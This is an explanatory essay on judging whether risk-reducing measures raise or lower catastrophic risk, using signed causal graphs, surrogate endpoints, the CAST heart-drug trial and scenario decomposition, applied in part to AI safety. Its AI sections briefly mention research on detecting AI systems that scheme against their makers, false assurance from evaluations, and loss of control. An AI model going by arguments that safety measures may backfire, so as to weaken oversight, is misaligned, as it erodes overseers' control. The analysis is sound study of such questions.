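# Analytic methods for risk mechanisms whose direction of effect is unknown

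## What does it mean for the direction of a risk effect to be unknown?

A measure meant to prevent a catastrophe can also make one more likely. Nuclear explosives stockpiled to protect a country from an asteroid might be used in a war, and a test that finds an AI model harmless might lead its makers to release something dangerous. Analysts who study such measures want to know first whether a measure raises or lowers the risk, and then by how much. To find out, they draw graphs of causes and mark whether each factor raises or lowers the next, divide the future into scenarios, model how rivals will react, put conditional questions to forecasters, and appoint critics to challenge the result. These methods all need a clear definition of the direction of a risk effect.

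Catastrophic risk is the probability, over a stated period, of an event that kills or disempowers people on a very large scale. R₁ is that probability if somebody takes an action, and R₀ is the probability over the same period if nobody does. The action's effect is R₁ − R₀. Its direction, or sign, is negative if the action lowers the risk and positive if the action raises it. The action is either taken or not, so nobody observes the difference between R₁ and R₀. R₀ has to include whatever other people would have done without the action, so it is not simply today's risk.

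Suppose R₀ is 5 percent over twenty years. In one case, an analyst is sure that the action would lower the risk but can't say whether to 4.9 percent or to 2 percent. She knows the direction of the effect but not its size. In a second case, she has good grounds for placing R₁ between 4.99 and 5.01 percent, so the effect is near zero and its direction hardly matters. In the third and troublesome case, the action could, for all she knows, lower the risk to 2 percent or raise it to 9 percent. Her best guess may be about 5 percent in both the second and third cases, so a summary that gives only the best guess will make them look alike. Yet further study could be very valuable in the third case and would be a waste in the second.

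Medicine has conventions for keeping these states apart. Reviews that pool clinical trials often report a risk ratio, the risk among treated patients divided by the risk among untreated ones, with an interval of values that the data allow. *Calcium supplementation during pregnancy and maternal and offspring bone health* reports a positive effect only if the whole interval lies below 1. It calls the effect unknown, a separate label from "no positive effect", if at least two trials exist and the interval still runs from under 0.5 to over 2, so that the treatment might halve the risk or double it. *Corticosteroids for improving patient-relevant outcomes in HELLP syndrome*, which concerns a dangerous complication of pregnancy, lowered its rating of the evidence by three levels where an interval "includes both large benefit and large harm", and by two where it allowed large benefit and only small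 harm. An analyst of catastrophes has no trials to pool and must supply the interval from judgment, but the same distinction applies.

### Where the doubt comes from

A pathway is a chain of causes that leads from an action to a change in risk. Most actions have more than one, and the direction of the overall effect becomes doubtful when pathways oppose each other. For example, nuclear explosives could push an asteroid off course, but a programme that keeps them ready might also hold back disarmament and so make nuclear war more likely. *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, a summary from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), describes a 2019 paper in which the institute's director, Seth Baum, weighed these two risks against each other. Scientists have measured the asteroid risk fairly well, and nuclear deflection reduces it less than it might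 seem, since other techniques may be enough for many missions. But Baum could not tell whether nuclear weapons raise the risk of violent conflict, by making major wars more severe, or lower it, by deterring them, so the direction of the war pathway was itself unknown. He leaned towards a net increase in risk, with low confidence.

People also sometimes take more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer, and this response, called risk compensation, can undo the measure's benefit. In 1964 engineers built new levees at Char Jabbar, a village in Bangladesh, and settlers moved in behind them. In November 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees and about 6,000 people died, as Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues recount in *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (2020). The researchers also compared places along the Jamuna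 River. The flood of 2017 killed 3 people per 100,000 in a rural area behind a levee and 1 per 100,000 in a rural area without one, although the water covered similar shares of protected and unprotected land. It killed 2 per 100,000 in the better protected of two towns and 1 per 100,000 in the other.

Given the populations that Ferdous and colleagues report, the four rates together represent only about nine deaths. The places also differ in ways other than their levees, such as literacy, so the researchers urge caution. They worry about a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together even if neither affects the other. If engineers built the strongest levees where the river was most dangerous, strong levees and high mortality would go together even if no levee had caused a death. The evidence that people move towards apparent safety is stronger than the evidence that more of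 them die as a result. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* reports that 24 percent of developed land in the United States lies within 250 metres of the official 100-year floodplain, though flooding can extend beyond the floodplain's boundary.

A measure may also help in some circumstances and harm in others, so the direction of its overall effect depends on the mix. The dengue vaccine Dengvaxia is an example. In trials with children aged 9 to 16, it cut severe dengue by 84 percent over five years among those who had already had the disease. Among those who had never had it, severe dengue was 132 percent more common in the vaccinated than in the unvaccinated. More than 830,000 children in the Philippines had received at least one dose before the authorities suspended the programme in 2017. Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the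 proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, assumed that 85 percent of these children had had dengue before. If so, the programme would reduce severe cases by about 70 percent, preventing about ten for every one it caused. With the same relative risks, the vaccine would do more harm than good in a population where fewer than about 36 percent of children have had dengue.

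Even in this example, the harmful effect is less certain than it sounds. For never-infected children aged 9 to 16, the interval ran from 0.47 to 12.56, wide enough to count as "unknown" by the calcium reviewers' rule. The whole interval lay above 1 only when the analysts included children as young as 2. A later review, *Efficacy, Immunogenicity, Safety, and Evidence Independence of CYD-TDV and TAK-003 Dengue Vaccines*, describes the same split after six years of follow-up, and the interval for the older never-infected group again did not exclude zero effect.

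After floods or vaccinations, people can count the dead and the sick. The largest catastrophes offer no such record, so analysts rely on surrogate measures, which are easy to observe and stand in for the outcome that matters. Some surrogates are reliable. Lowering high blood pressure does a patient no immediate good, as Ellenberg pointed out in *Surrogate endpoints* (1993), but trials had shown that it prevents heart attacks and strokes, so a new drug need only be shown to lower blood pressure. Other surrogates indicate the wrong direction of effect. In a trial that began in 1987, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress premature heartbeats, hoping to prevent sudden death. The drugs suppressed the beats, so the treatment was a success by that measure, but by 1989, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports, more patients had died on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide,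 than on a placebo.

### The same doubt in AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing great harm, and three of its activities have drawn this kind of suspicion.

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, and developers use evaluations to find dangerous abilities before releasing a model. Their suspected harm is false assurance, which is confidence in a system's safety that the evidence does not support.

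Interpretability research studies the internal computations of AI models. It might let people catch a deceptive model by looking inside it, but it might also help engineers build stronger models. That would be a capabilities externality, a side effect of safety work that makes AI systems more powerful in general.

Defensive AI is AI that people use to find and repair weaknesses or to detect and stop attacks. It might fix flaws in a hospital's or a power grid's software before criminals exploit them. But the same tool can also help attackers find those flaws, and defenders cannot be sure of keeping it to themselves.

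People who work in the field voice these doubts too. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI developer Anthropic, discussed them with Rob Wiblin in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview 80,000 Hours published in October 2025. Wiblin asked whether someone on a well-defined safety project could be 60 percent confident of doing good, or only 51. Karnofsky thought the figure was lower than 51, and said it would get closer to "50+ε%", where ε is an arbitrarily small positive number, as people learn about more considerations. His example was research on detecting whether an AI is scheming against its makers. This research might draw people away from another approach that would have worked, or it might work tolerably well and leave them thinking the problem is closer to being solved than it is.

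Karnofsky's remark was about effects on the whole future, over billions of years. For narrower aims, he would probably accept odds of something like 60/40. Some of his doubts were also about what would count as a good outcome. He suggested, for example, that AI systems might turn out to be better than the humans who control them. Such doubts do not affect R₁ − R₀, which depends only on how probable the catastrophe is. He did not conclude that people should stop working on AI safety, which he called a great cause to work in. Whether to act on a slight advantage when the stakes are enormous is a question for decision rules.

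Elias Schmied (2026) took Karnofsky's remark as the starting point for *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, which he posted on a forum for effective altruists in June 2026. The harms he lists include bad regulation, campaigning that turns people against the cause, and weak research that makes companies look safer than they are. He also lists capabilities externalities, which for him go beyond technical spillovers. Safety work can bring talent, money and attention to AI, and he holds that activity by people worried about safety contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of his other entries, such as the possibility that rule by humans with powerful AI would be worse than rule by AI, are again about the value of outcomes. A reader of the list on the forum LessWrong added a harm that bears on defensive AI, which is that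 security software often runs with high privileges and has a long history of giving attackers a new way in.

In *Quotes*, a collection of recent statements about how safety work can backfire, Helen Toner observes in an interview with Wiblin that having only a few AI companies would make coordination and regulation easier, but would also leave a small group holding an extremely powerful technology. Wiblin notes that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Concentrating AI in a few hands seems worth the risk at the high end of that range but creates more risk than it removes at the low end, so the direction of the effect depends on a probability on which experts differ by a factor of 500. Wei Dai argues that company leaders are unlikely to release a system while a problem they can see and understand remains unsolved, so solving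 it brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems they cannot see. *Quotes* expresses doubt that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to call a given project good or bad in expectation without making an arbitrary choice.

However, a list of possible harms shows only that opposing pathways may exist, not how large their effects are, and one could write a similar list for almost any human undertaking. Schmied himself put the chance that AI safety has done more good than harm so far at "maybe 60%", and said it would take little to change his mind.

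The opposing view is that people who think in advance about how a system could fail will sometimes make things worse, but on average should do better than people who give it no thought. Wiblin argued a version of this in the interview, saying that if every safety project doubled in size, it would seem harsh to rate the chance of improvement at only 51 percent. Karnofsky agreed, on the ground that noise shrinks as the sample grows. The arithmetic supports this. If 101 independent projects each have a 55 percent chance of doing one unit of good and a 45 percent chance of doing one unit of harm, the chance that together they do more good than harm is about 84 percent.

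This argument depends on the projects being independent. If all 101 projects cause harm by speeding up AI development in the same way, they will fail together, and adding more will not help. Karnofsky agreed on the condition that people's efforts are at least partly uncorrelated. So both views can be right, one about the field as a whole and the other about a single project, as long as the projects do not share a flaw.

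### What would settle a direction

An analyst can determine the direction of an effect without knowing the size of every pathway. She can do so by showing that the minimum possible benefit from the helpful pathways exceeds the maximum possible harm from the harmful ones, or that the minimum harm exceeds the maximum benefit. To show this, she must have identified the pathways that matter, and she must know what would happen without the action, how people will respond to it, and how common the circumstances are in which it does harm. She must also express the benefits and harms in the same unit.

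*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, uses the hazard rate, which is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened before. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which makes the probability of catastrophe within the year 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Slower development can raise the risk by adding months of exposure at a dangerous stage, but it can also lower the risk by giving safety researchers time to learn things that reduce the hazard in every later month. In a related model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), whether delay lowers the risk depends on which of two effects is larger. Comparing them requires knowing how much hazard a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

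## Can the direction be worked out from the signs of each causal step?

An analyst may know whether each step in a causal pathway raises or lowers the next variable, even if nobody has measured the size of any effect. For example, nobody can say how much a stock of nuclear explosives would improve the odds of deflecting an asteroid, but it is very unlikely to worsen them. Analysts can combine the signs of the steps in a signed causal graph to try to work out the direction of the overall effect.

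In a causal graph, an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. *Causal Diagrams*, a guide to using these graphs in epidemiology, points out that the arrows do not show whether the effect is an increase or a decrease. The analyst therefore has to add a plus or a minus to each arrow. The computer scientist Michael Wellman worked out rules for doing this in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* and in a longer article of 1990. His networks keep the arrows but use signs instead of the table of probabilities that a numerical model needs for every variable.

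### What a plus or a minus means

Take two events, A and B, with an arrow from A to B. The arrow gets a plus if

Pr(B | A, x) ≥ Pr(B | not A, x) for every x,

where x is any combination of the other things that act directly on B. A minus reverses the inequality, and a question mark means that neither holds or that nobody knows.

This definition requires the inequality to hold in all circumstances. The arrow from the vaccine Dengvaxia to severe dengue gets no minus, because the vaccine appears to have harmed children who had never had dengue. The definition also allows a plus when A has no effect on B, so a plus means only that A does not lower the probability of B.

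If the effect has more than two values, a plus requires that more of the cause never lowers the chance of the effect exceeding any threshold. This is stricter than requiring a higher average, as Liu and Wellman (1998) explain in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*. In *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, VanderWeele and Robins (2009) define an even stronger plus, under which more of the cause never means less of the effect in any individual case. Nobody can check this from data, because the same patient is never seen both treated and untreated. Their weaker version, which matches Wellman's definition, concerns only probabilities and can be tested.

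Signs multiply along a path. If A affects C only through B, and nothing else links them, the effect of A on C is a product of two differences:

Pr(C | A) − Pr(C | not A) = [Pr(B | A) − Pr(B | not A)] × [Pr(C | B) − Pr(C | not B)].

Suppose A raises the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.7, and B lowers the probability of C from 0.5 to 0.1. Multiplying the differences, +0.5 and −0.4, gives −0.2, so A lowers the probability of C by 0.2. An analyst who knows only the signs can still multiply them to find the direction. A plus and a minus give a minus, two minuses give a plus, and a zero anywhere on the path makes the effect of the whole path zero.

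Signs add across parallel paths. Two paths with the same sign give a total effect of that sign. If their signs differ, the sign of the total is ambiguous, written "?", because the sum of a positive and a negative number can have either sign. Adding another path to an ambiguous total leaves it ambiguous.

The asteroid case can be drawn as a small graph. A programme to keep nuclear explosives ready might affect the probability of a catastrophe along three paths.

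| Path from the programme to a catastrophe | Signs of the arrows | Sign of the path |
|---|---|---|
| better chance of deflection → asteroid disaster | +, − | − |
| larger arsenals → major wars → war disaster | +, −, + | − |
| larger arsenals → severity of a war → war disaster | +, +, + | + |

The second path is deterrence. Two of the three paths lower the risk and one raises it, but the sign of the total is unknown because the one increase could be larger than the two decreases together. Baum found that the combined effect of the two war paths is ambiguous even without the asteroid path.

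So signs alone determine the direction only if all the paths have the same sign. VanderWeele and Robins prove that if every directed path from A to the outcome is positive, and the analyst has accounted for common causes, the average outcome never falls as A rises. People seldom disagree about measures that lower the risk through every pathway, so the method is least informative in the disputed cases where an analyst would want it.

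An ambiguous effect also makes the effects that follow from it ambiguous. In an example from Liu and Wellman, a flu shot improves well-being by preventing flu and reduces it by causing pain, so its total effect gets a question mark. The effect stays ambiguous in any larger graph that contains this pattern. If a person's decision to see a doctor depends on their well-being, the direction of the shot's effect on that decision can't be worked out from the graph either.

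Signs can rule out bad plans even when they cannot pick the best one. Wellman considers a patient who may have a disease, a treatment with side effects, and a test that carries some risk of its own. There are eight possible strategies, and the signs eliminate five of them whatever the numbers are. One of the five is to run the test and then treat the patient regardless of the result, which adds the risk of the test without affecting the treatment decision. The remaining three strategies are to do nothing, to treat without testing, and to test and treat only if the result is positive, and choosing among them requires numbers.

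### Resolving an ambiguous sign

The obvious remedy is to estimate the size of each causal step. In a linear model, where each unit of a cause changes its effect by a fixed amount, the total effect of an action is the sum of its direct effect and its effect through an intermediate variable. Vansteelandt, in *Mediation analysis*, credits this standard approach to Baron and Kenny (1986). If the action changes the intermediate variable by a, each unit of that variable changes the outcome by b, and the direct effect is c, then the total effect is ab + c. With a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = −0.3, the indirect path contributes +0.2 and the total is −0.1. For the same a and b, the total effect changes sign at c = −0.2.

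Exact values aren't always necessary. Suppose the analyst knows only that a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.3 and 0.5. The indirect effect is then between 0.12 and 0.30, so if c = −0.3, the total effect cannot be positive.

Renooij and van der Gaag (1999), in *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution*, use even less information. They ask experts only whether each influence is larger than some cut-off (strong) or smaller (weak). In their invented example, antibiotics can prevent diarrhoea by curing typhoid fever, but can also cause it by disturbing the gut's bacteria. With a cut-off of 0.30, both influences on the typhoid path are strong, so that path lowers the probability of diarrhoea by at least 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Both influences on the bacterial path are weak, so that path raises the probability by at most 0.09, and on balance antibiotics do not make diarrhoea more likely.

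The comparison works because both paths have two steps. If the strong path had three, its guaranteed effect would shrink to 0.027 and the weak path could outweigh it, so Renooij and van der Gaag track each path's length. Arguments about catastrophes often have many steps, so even if every step is strong, the guaranteed effect on the final outcome is small.

In the worst case, finding the direction of an effect is not much easier than finding its size. Liu and Wellman proved that resolving an ambiguous sign is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large graph. They also tested a compromise on random networks of ten variables, replacing signs with numbers one variable at a time until the direction was clear. This took about 70 percent of the steps of a full numerical solution in sparse networks and about 85 percent in dense ones. They used only networks in which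 a definite direction existed, and they already had the numbers, which an analyst of catastrophic risk usually lacks.

Some question marks have a different origin, in a single arrow whose effect depends on circumstances. Bolt, Renooij and van der Gaag (2003), in *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs*, give such an arrow a situational sign, which is valid only for what people currently know. In their invented example, a training session makes fit people feel better and unfit people feel worse. If the probability that a person is fit is 0.4, the chance of feeling well is 0.39 after training and 0.51 without it, so the situational sign is minus. The effect grows in a straight line with the probability of being fit, and it turns positive at about 0.67. (The figures imply that training adds about 15 percentage points for the fit and takes away about 30 for the unfit.)

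News that the person is probably less fit than expected leaves the minus sign in place, but news that they are probably fitter turns it into a question mark, because without numbers nobody can tell whether the probability of being fit has passed 0.67. If we learn for certain whether the person is fit, the arrow gets an ordinary sign. Bolt and colleagues call a variable like fitness a provoker. For the dengue vaccine, the provoker is earlier infection, which a blood test can reveal before vaccination.

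When an arrow is ambiguous, it is therefore worth looking for the provoker, if people can observe it. In Wiblin's example of concentrating AI in a few companies, the provoker is how likely a catastrophic loss of control would be, and no test will show that in advance.

### The surrogate paradox

All of these methods assume that the graph is complete. If an arrow is missing, they can give a definite answer with the wrong sign. Medical researchers have studied this failure closely in work on surrogate measures. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, so multiplying the two positive signs implies that the treatment improves the outcome. The surrogate paradox occurs when both premises are true and the treatment still does harm.

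A less serious failure occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate but does not help the patient. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, give the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that American regulators approved because it reduced plaque in the brain. They report that later results showed no effect on patient outcomes and that the manufacturer withdrew the drug. They contrast it with the diabetes drug Jardiance, which regulators approved for its effect on blood glucose and which also turned out to reduce deaths from heart disease.

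VanderWeele traced the paradox to three causes, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists as questions to ask about any proposed surrogate. The first is that the treatment may harm the patient by a route that bypasses the surrogate. In the linear example above, the path through the intermediate variable contributes +0.2, but the direct effect of −0.3 outweighs it. The second is that a confounder may explain the association between the surrogate and the outcome. Healthier patients may have both better surrogate values and longer lives, while the surrogate itself does nothing for survival or shortens it.

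The last question is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it. For example, a treatment given to 100 patients might turn a bad surrogate good in 60 whose survival doesn't depend on the surrogate. It might also turn a good surrogate bad in 20 who live only if the surrogate is good, and leave the other 20 unaffected. This treatment raises the number of patients with a good surrogate by 40, and giving all 100 a good surrogate instead of a bad one would save 20 lives, but the treatment kills 20 patients and saves none.

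The paradox can arise even if the treatment acts only through the surrogate. *Qualitative evaluation of associations by the transitivity of the association signs* (Jiang, Ding and Geng, 2014) gives an example that can be read as a treatment, a surrogate with a score of 0, 1 or 2, and survival. Among the untreated, 60 percent score 0 and 40 percent score 2, for an average of 0.8. Everyone who gets the treatment scores 1, so the treatment raises the average by 0.2. The chance of survival is 10 percent at a score of 0 or 1 and 90 percent at a score of 2, so a higher score never lowers it. But 42 percent of the untreated survive (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9), against 10 percent of the treated. The treatment raises the scores of people who would have scored 0, which doesn't improve their survival, and lowers the scores of people who would have scored 2, which cuts their chance of survival from 90 to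 10 percent.

This example is consistent with Wellman's rule for multiplying signs, because the first arrow doesn't qualify as a plus. A plus requires that the treatment not lower the chance of reaching any given score. Here the treatment raises the average score but cuts the chance of scoring 2 from 40 percent to zero. Jiang and colleagues prove that a treatment doesn't worsen the average outcome if it shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upward, the average outcome never worsens as the surrogate rises, and the surrogate accounts for the entire link between treatment and outcome. A higher average surrogate score can replace the first condition only if the outcome rises with the surrogate in a straight line.

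Statisticians have found other conditions that exclude the paradox when the surrogate doesn't carry the entire link. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, describe a pair that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2011. First, among either the treated or the untreated, patients with a better surrogate must on average have a better outcome. Second, at every value of the surrogate, treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones. Suppose the treatment in a randomised trial shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upward, and the first condition holds among the untreated. By that condition, replacing the untreated group's surrogate values with the treated group's cannot worsen the untreated group's average outcome. By the second condition, then replacing the untreated outcome at each surrogate value with the treated outcome cannot worsen the average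 either. The result is the treated group's average outcome, which is therefore at least as good as the untreated group's.

These conditions only rule out harm to the average outcome. Ma and colleagues constructed a case in which the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, improving the surrogate harms nobody, and the average outcome improves by 3 percentage points, yet the treatment harms 23.5 percent of patients. That harm would matter to a doctor, but for a catastrophe that strikes everyone together, R₁ − R₀ corresponds to the average.

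A more serious limitation is that checking the conditions requires data on the real outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that can be tested because they involve only observed data, but someone must have observed the outcome at least once. Hsiao and colleagues point out that researchers use a surrogate when a new study will not measure the outcome, so they can test the conditions only in an earlier study and must assume that nothing has changed since. Their method relaxes this assumption. It takes the relationship between surrogate and outcome from the earlier study, generates many slightly different versions of it, and counts how often the treatment comes out harmful in the new study. If small changes are enough to reverse the direction, the surrogate is unreliable. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying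 Surrogate Resilience* (2026) addresses the same question using several earlier trials. Both methods need earlier data on the outcome, and no such study exists for the largest catastrophes.

### The heart-drug trial

The clearest real case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began testing heart drugs in 1987. The reasoning before the trial followed the two-step path. Heart-attack survivors with frequent premature beats were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats ought to save lives. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs when the trial began.

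The design favored the surrogate, because the investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and admitted to the main trial only those whose premature beats a drug had suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. The final report on encainide and flecainide, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, covers 755 patients on one of the two drugs and 743 on a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 patients (8.3 percent) died on the drugs and 26 (3.5 percent) died on the placebo. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on the placebo.

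The usual explanation is that the causal diagram omitted an arrow, since a drug that changes the heart's electrical signals can suppress harmless extra beats and also set off a fatal rhythm. But the trial could detect the harm without anyone knowing this. It assigned the drug at random, so confounding could not explain a gap that large, and the difference in deaths included the drug's effects through every pathway, even those missing from the diagram.

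Without the placebo group, the harm would have been very hard to see, because heart-attack survivors often die suddenly and a death that the drug caused looks like one that it failed to prevent. For the same reason, nobody could have counted the deaths from flecainide (brand name Tambocor) one by one. The figure of more than 50,000 that Ma and colleagues cite is therefore an extrapolation, and there is reason to be careful with it.

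Catastrophic risks rarely permit a trial like this. Suppose an action raises the probability of a catastrophe over twenty years from 5 to 9 percent. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 630 worlds in each arm, watched for twenty years, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. CAST had about 750 patients in each arm, but there is only one world. It would also be unethical to expose people to a possible catastrophe to count the results. Countries and companies are poor substitutes for worlds because they react to one another, so an action by one changes the risk for those in the control group.

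Researchers can sometimes test a single causal step in a trial, for example by giving a tool to randomly chosen volunteers and measuring whether it helps them find software flaws. They can also track surrogates such as near misses or, for AI models, scores on safety tests. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from these results, they still have to judge what the other steps are and how large their effects are, and they can't use a control group to find steps they have left out.

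## How does dividing the future into scenarios help to find the direction?

If signs alone do not determine the direction and nobody can run a trial, an analyst has to put rough numbers on the effect. A single number for the whole future is hard to estimate, because the same action may help in peacetime and do harm in a war. Scenario decomposition divides the future into cases that do not overlap and together cover every possibility. The analyst estimates the effect in each case and adds up the results, weighted by probability.

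An action can change how dangerous a scenario is, and it can also change how likely the scenario is. Let p be a scenario's probability without the action and r the risk of catastrophe within it. The action changes these by Δp and Δr, so the risk within the scenario after the action is r′ = r + Δr. Then

R₁ − R₀ = Σ p × Δr + Σ Δp × r′,

where Σ means a sum over all scenarios. This is an identity, not an approximation. R₀ is the sum of p × r, R₁ is the sum of (p + Δp) × r′, and subtracting one from the other gives the formula.

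Here is an invented example with three scenarios for relations between the great powers.

| Scenario | Probability | Risk without the action | Effect of the action | Probability × effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.5 | 5% | −2 points | −1.0 |
| Rivalry | 0.3 | 10% | −1 point | −0.3 |
| Conflict | 0.2 | 20% | +6 points | +1.2 |

The last column adds up to −0.1, so the action lowers the total risk from 9.5 to 9.4 percent. But suppose the action also moves 0.02 of probability from cooperation to conflict. After the action, the risk is 3 percent under cooperation and 26 percent under conflict, so this shift adds 0.02 × (26 − 3) = 0.46 percentage points. The net effect is then −0.1 + 0.46 = +0.36 points, so the action raises the total risk.

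The break-even point is the size of shift at which the net effect is zero. Here it is 0.1 ÷ 23, or about 0.004, and hardly anyone can judge the probability of a conflict that finely. Even without a shift, the direction would change if the harm under conflict were more than 6.5 points instead of 6, or if the probability of conflict were above about 0.213 instead of 0.2. An analyst who got these results should not claim to know the direction. If the harm under conflict were only 1 point, however, the net effect would be −1.1 points, and the shift would have to be more than 0.06 to reverse the direction.

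An action can lower the risk in every scenario and still raise the total risk. If the action reduced the risk under conflict by 1 point, its effects within scenarios would lower the total by 1.5 points. But moving 0.10 of probability from cooperation to conflict would raise it by 1.6 points, for a net increase of 0.1. The levees that drew settlers to Char Jabbar may have worked this way.

Dividing the future into scenarios is most useful when the scenarios differ in what determines the direction of the effect. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, considers a delay in building superintelligent AI. Delay gives people more time to make AI safe, but it also prolongs their exposure to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, that superintelligent AI might remove. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the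 other risks combined, and to raise it otherwise. Scenarios that differ in the level of AI risk would therefore show when delay helps, but scenarios that differ only in which company leads would not.

Analysts of AI risk seldom put numbers on their scenarios. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, they usually express their uncertainty by discussing several scenarios in prose, which makes it difficult to use their work to compare policies.

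### Searching for the conditions under which a policy fails

People who disagree about the probabilities can still use scenarios. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a procedure for this, robust decision making, at the American research institute RAND. As Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, analysts start with candidate policies and a range for each uncertain quantity, rather than a best estimate of the future. They run a model hundreds or thousands of times with different combinations of values, look for the conditions under which each policy fails, revise the policies to cope with those conditions, and run the model again. They wait until after these steps to ask how likely the remaining bad conditions are.

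The search for those conditions is called scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines its scenarios as sets of future states in which a proposed policy misses its goals. Benjamin Bryant and Lempert describe a widely used version in *Thinking inside the box* (2010). An algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims off a thin slice of them, such as the runs with the lowest values of one quantity. Each time, it chooses the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs. The runs that are left lie in a "box", a set of simple limits on a few quantities. Analysts judge a box by its coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density, the share of runs inside it that are failures. They also want it to involve few quantities, so that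 people can understand it.

In the three-scenario example, suppose the probability of conflict ranges evenly from 0.1 to 0.3 and the harm under conflict from 2 to 10 points, while the other two scenarios keep their proportions and there is no shift between scenarios. The action then raises the total risk in about 39 percent of runs. The box "probability of conflict above 0.2 and harm above 6 points" contains about 64 percent of those runs (its coverage), and the action raises the total risk in about 99 percent of the runs in the box (its density). People who disagree about everything else can therefore concentrate on whether both conditions are likely to hold. The 39 percent depends on the ranges the analyst chose, so it is not the probability that the action does harm.

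Terrorism insurance in the United States is a case in which the direction of an effect was in dispute. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002, the federal government pays part of insurers' losses from very large attacks. This costs taxpayers money, but it also leaves fewer uninsured victims for the government to compensate. In *Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance*, Dixon, Lempert and colleagues (2007) assessed the programme and its alternatives with tools for comparing strategies under considerable uncertainty. According to the ProgramBusiness article *RAND Says TRIA Backstop Good for Insurance Marketplace Taxpayers*, they found that the programme lowers the average cost to taxpayers, assuming that attacks causing less than $40 billion of damage are far more likely than larger ones. A later RAND study, *The Impact on Federal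 Spending of Allowing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act to Expire* by LaTourrette and Clancy (2014), found that taxpayers pay less with the programme than without it when losses are below about $50 billion, and more when losses are higher.

The effect of this work is less clear. Congress extended the programme in December 2007 and again in January 2015, and RAND credits its research with influencing the debate. But the 2007 study also favoured a version of the programme that covered nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological attacks. Lempert called this version "a robust strategy" in Claims Journal's *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2007), but Congress did not require insurers to offer such cover.

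Another modelling effort had clearer results. Oil companies, fishermen, environmental groups and public agencies had argued for decades over what to do with California's old offshore oil platforms. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, that 20 of the 22 organisations then agreed on a plan, and that the state legislature made it law.

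### The climb to Armageddon

A philosophical argument that AI safety measures are dangerous makes a good test of scenario decomposition. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would then fall from a height that might kill her instead of one that might break a few bones.

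Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. (The philosophers suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to turn out.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

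It follows that we should not adopt safety measures. This version of the argument relies on expected values, so it requires only that later failures be worse on average. Some late failures may still do less harm than some early ones, because luck also affects how bad a failure is.

In the identity, each scenario is a level of power at which AI first fails, and safety measures shift probability towards the more dangerous levels. Suppose AI passes through a weak stage and then a strong one, with a 50 percent chance of failing at each. A failure causes a catastrophe 1 percent of the time at the weak stage and 20 percent of the time at the strong stage. If the first failure ends AI development for good, the total risk of catastrophe is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.5 × 20% = 5.5 percent. Now suppose a safety measure that works only on weak systems prevents four out of five of their failures, cutting their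 chance of failing to 10 percent. The total risk rises to 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.5 × 20% = 9.1 percent, because AI is now more likely to reach the strong stage.

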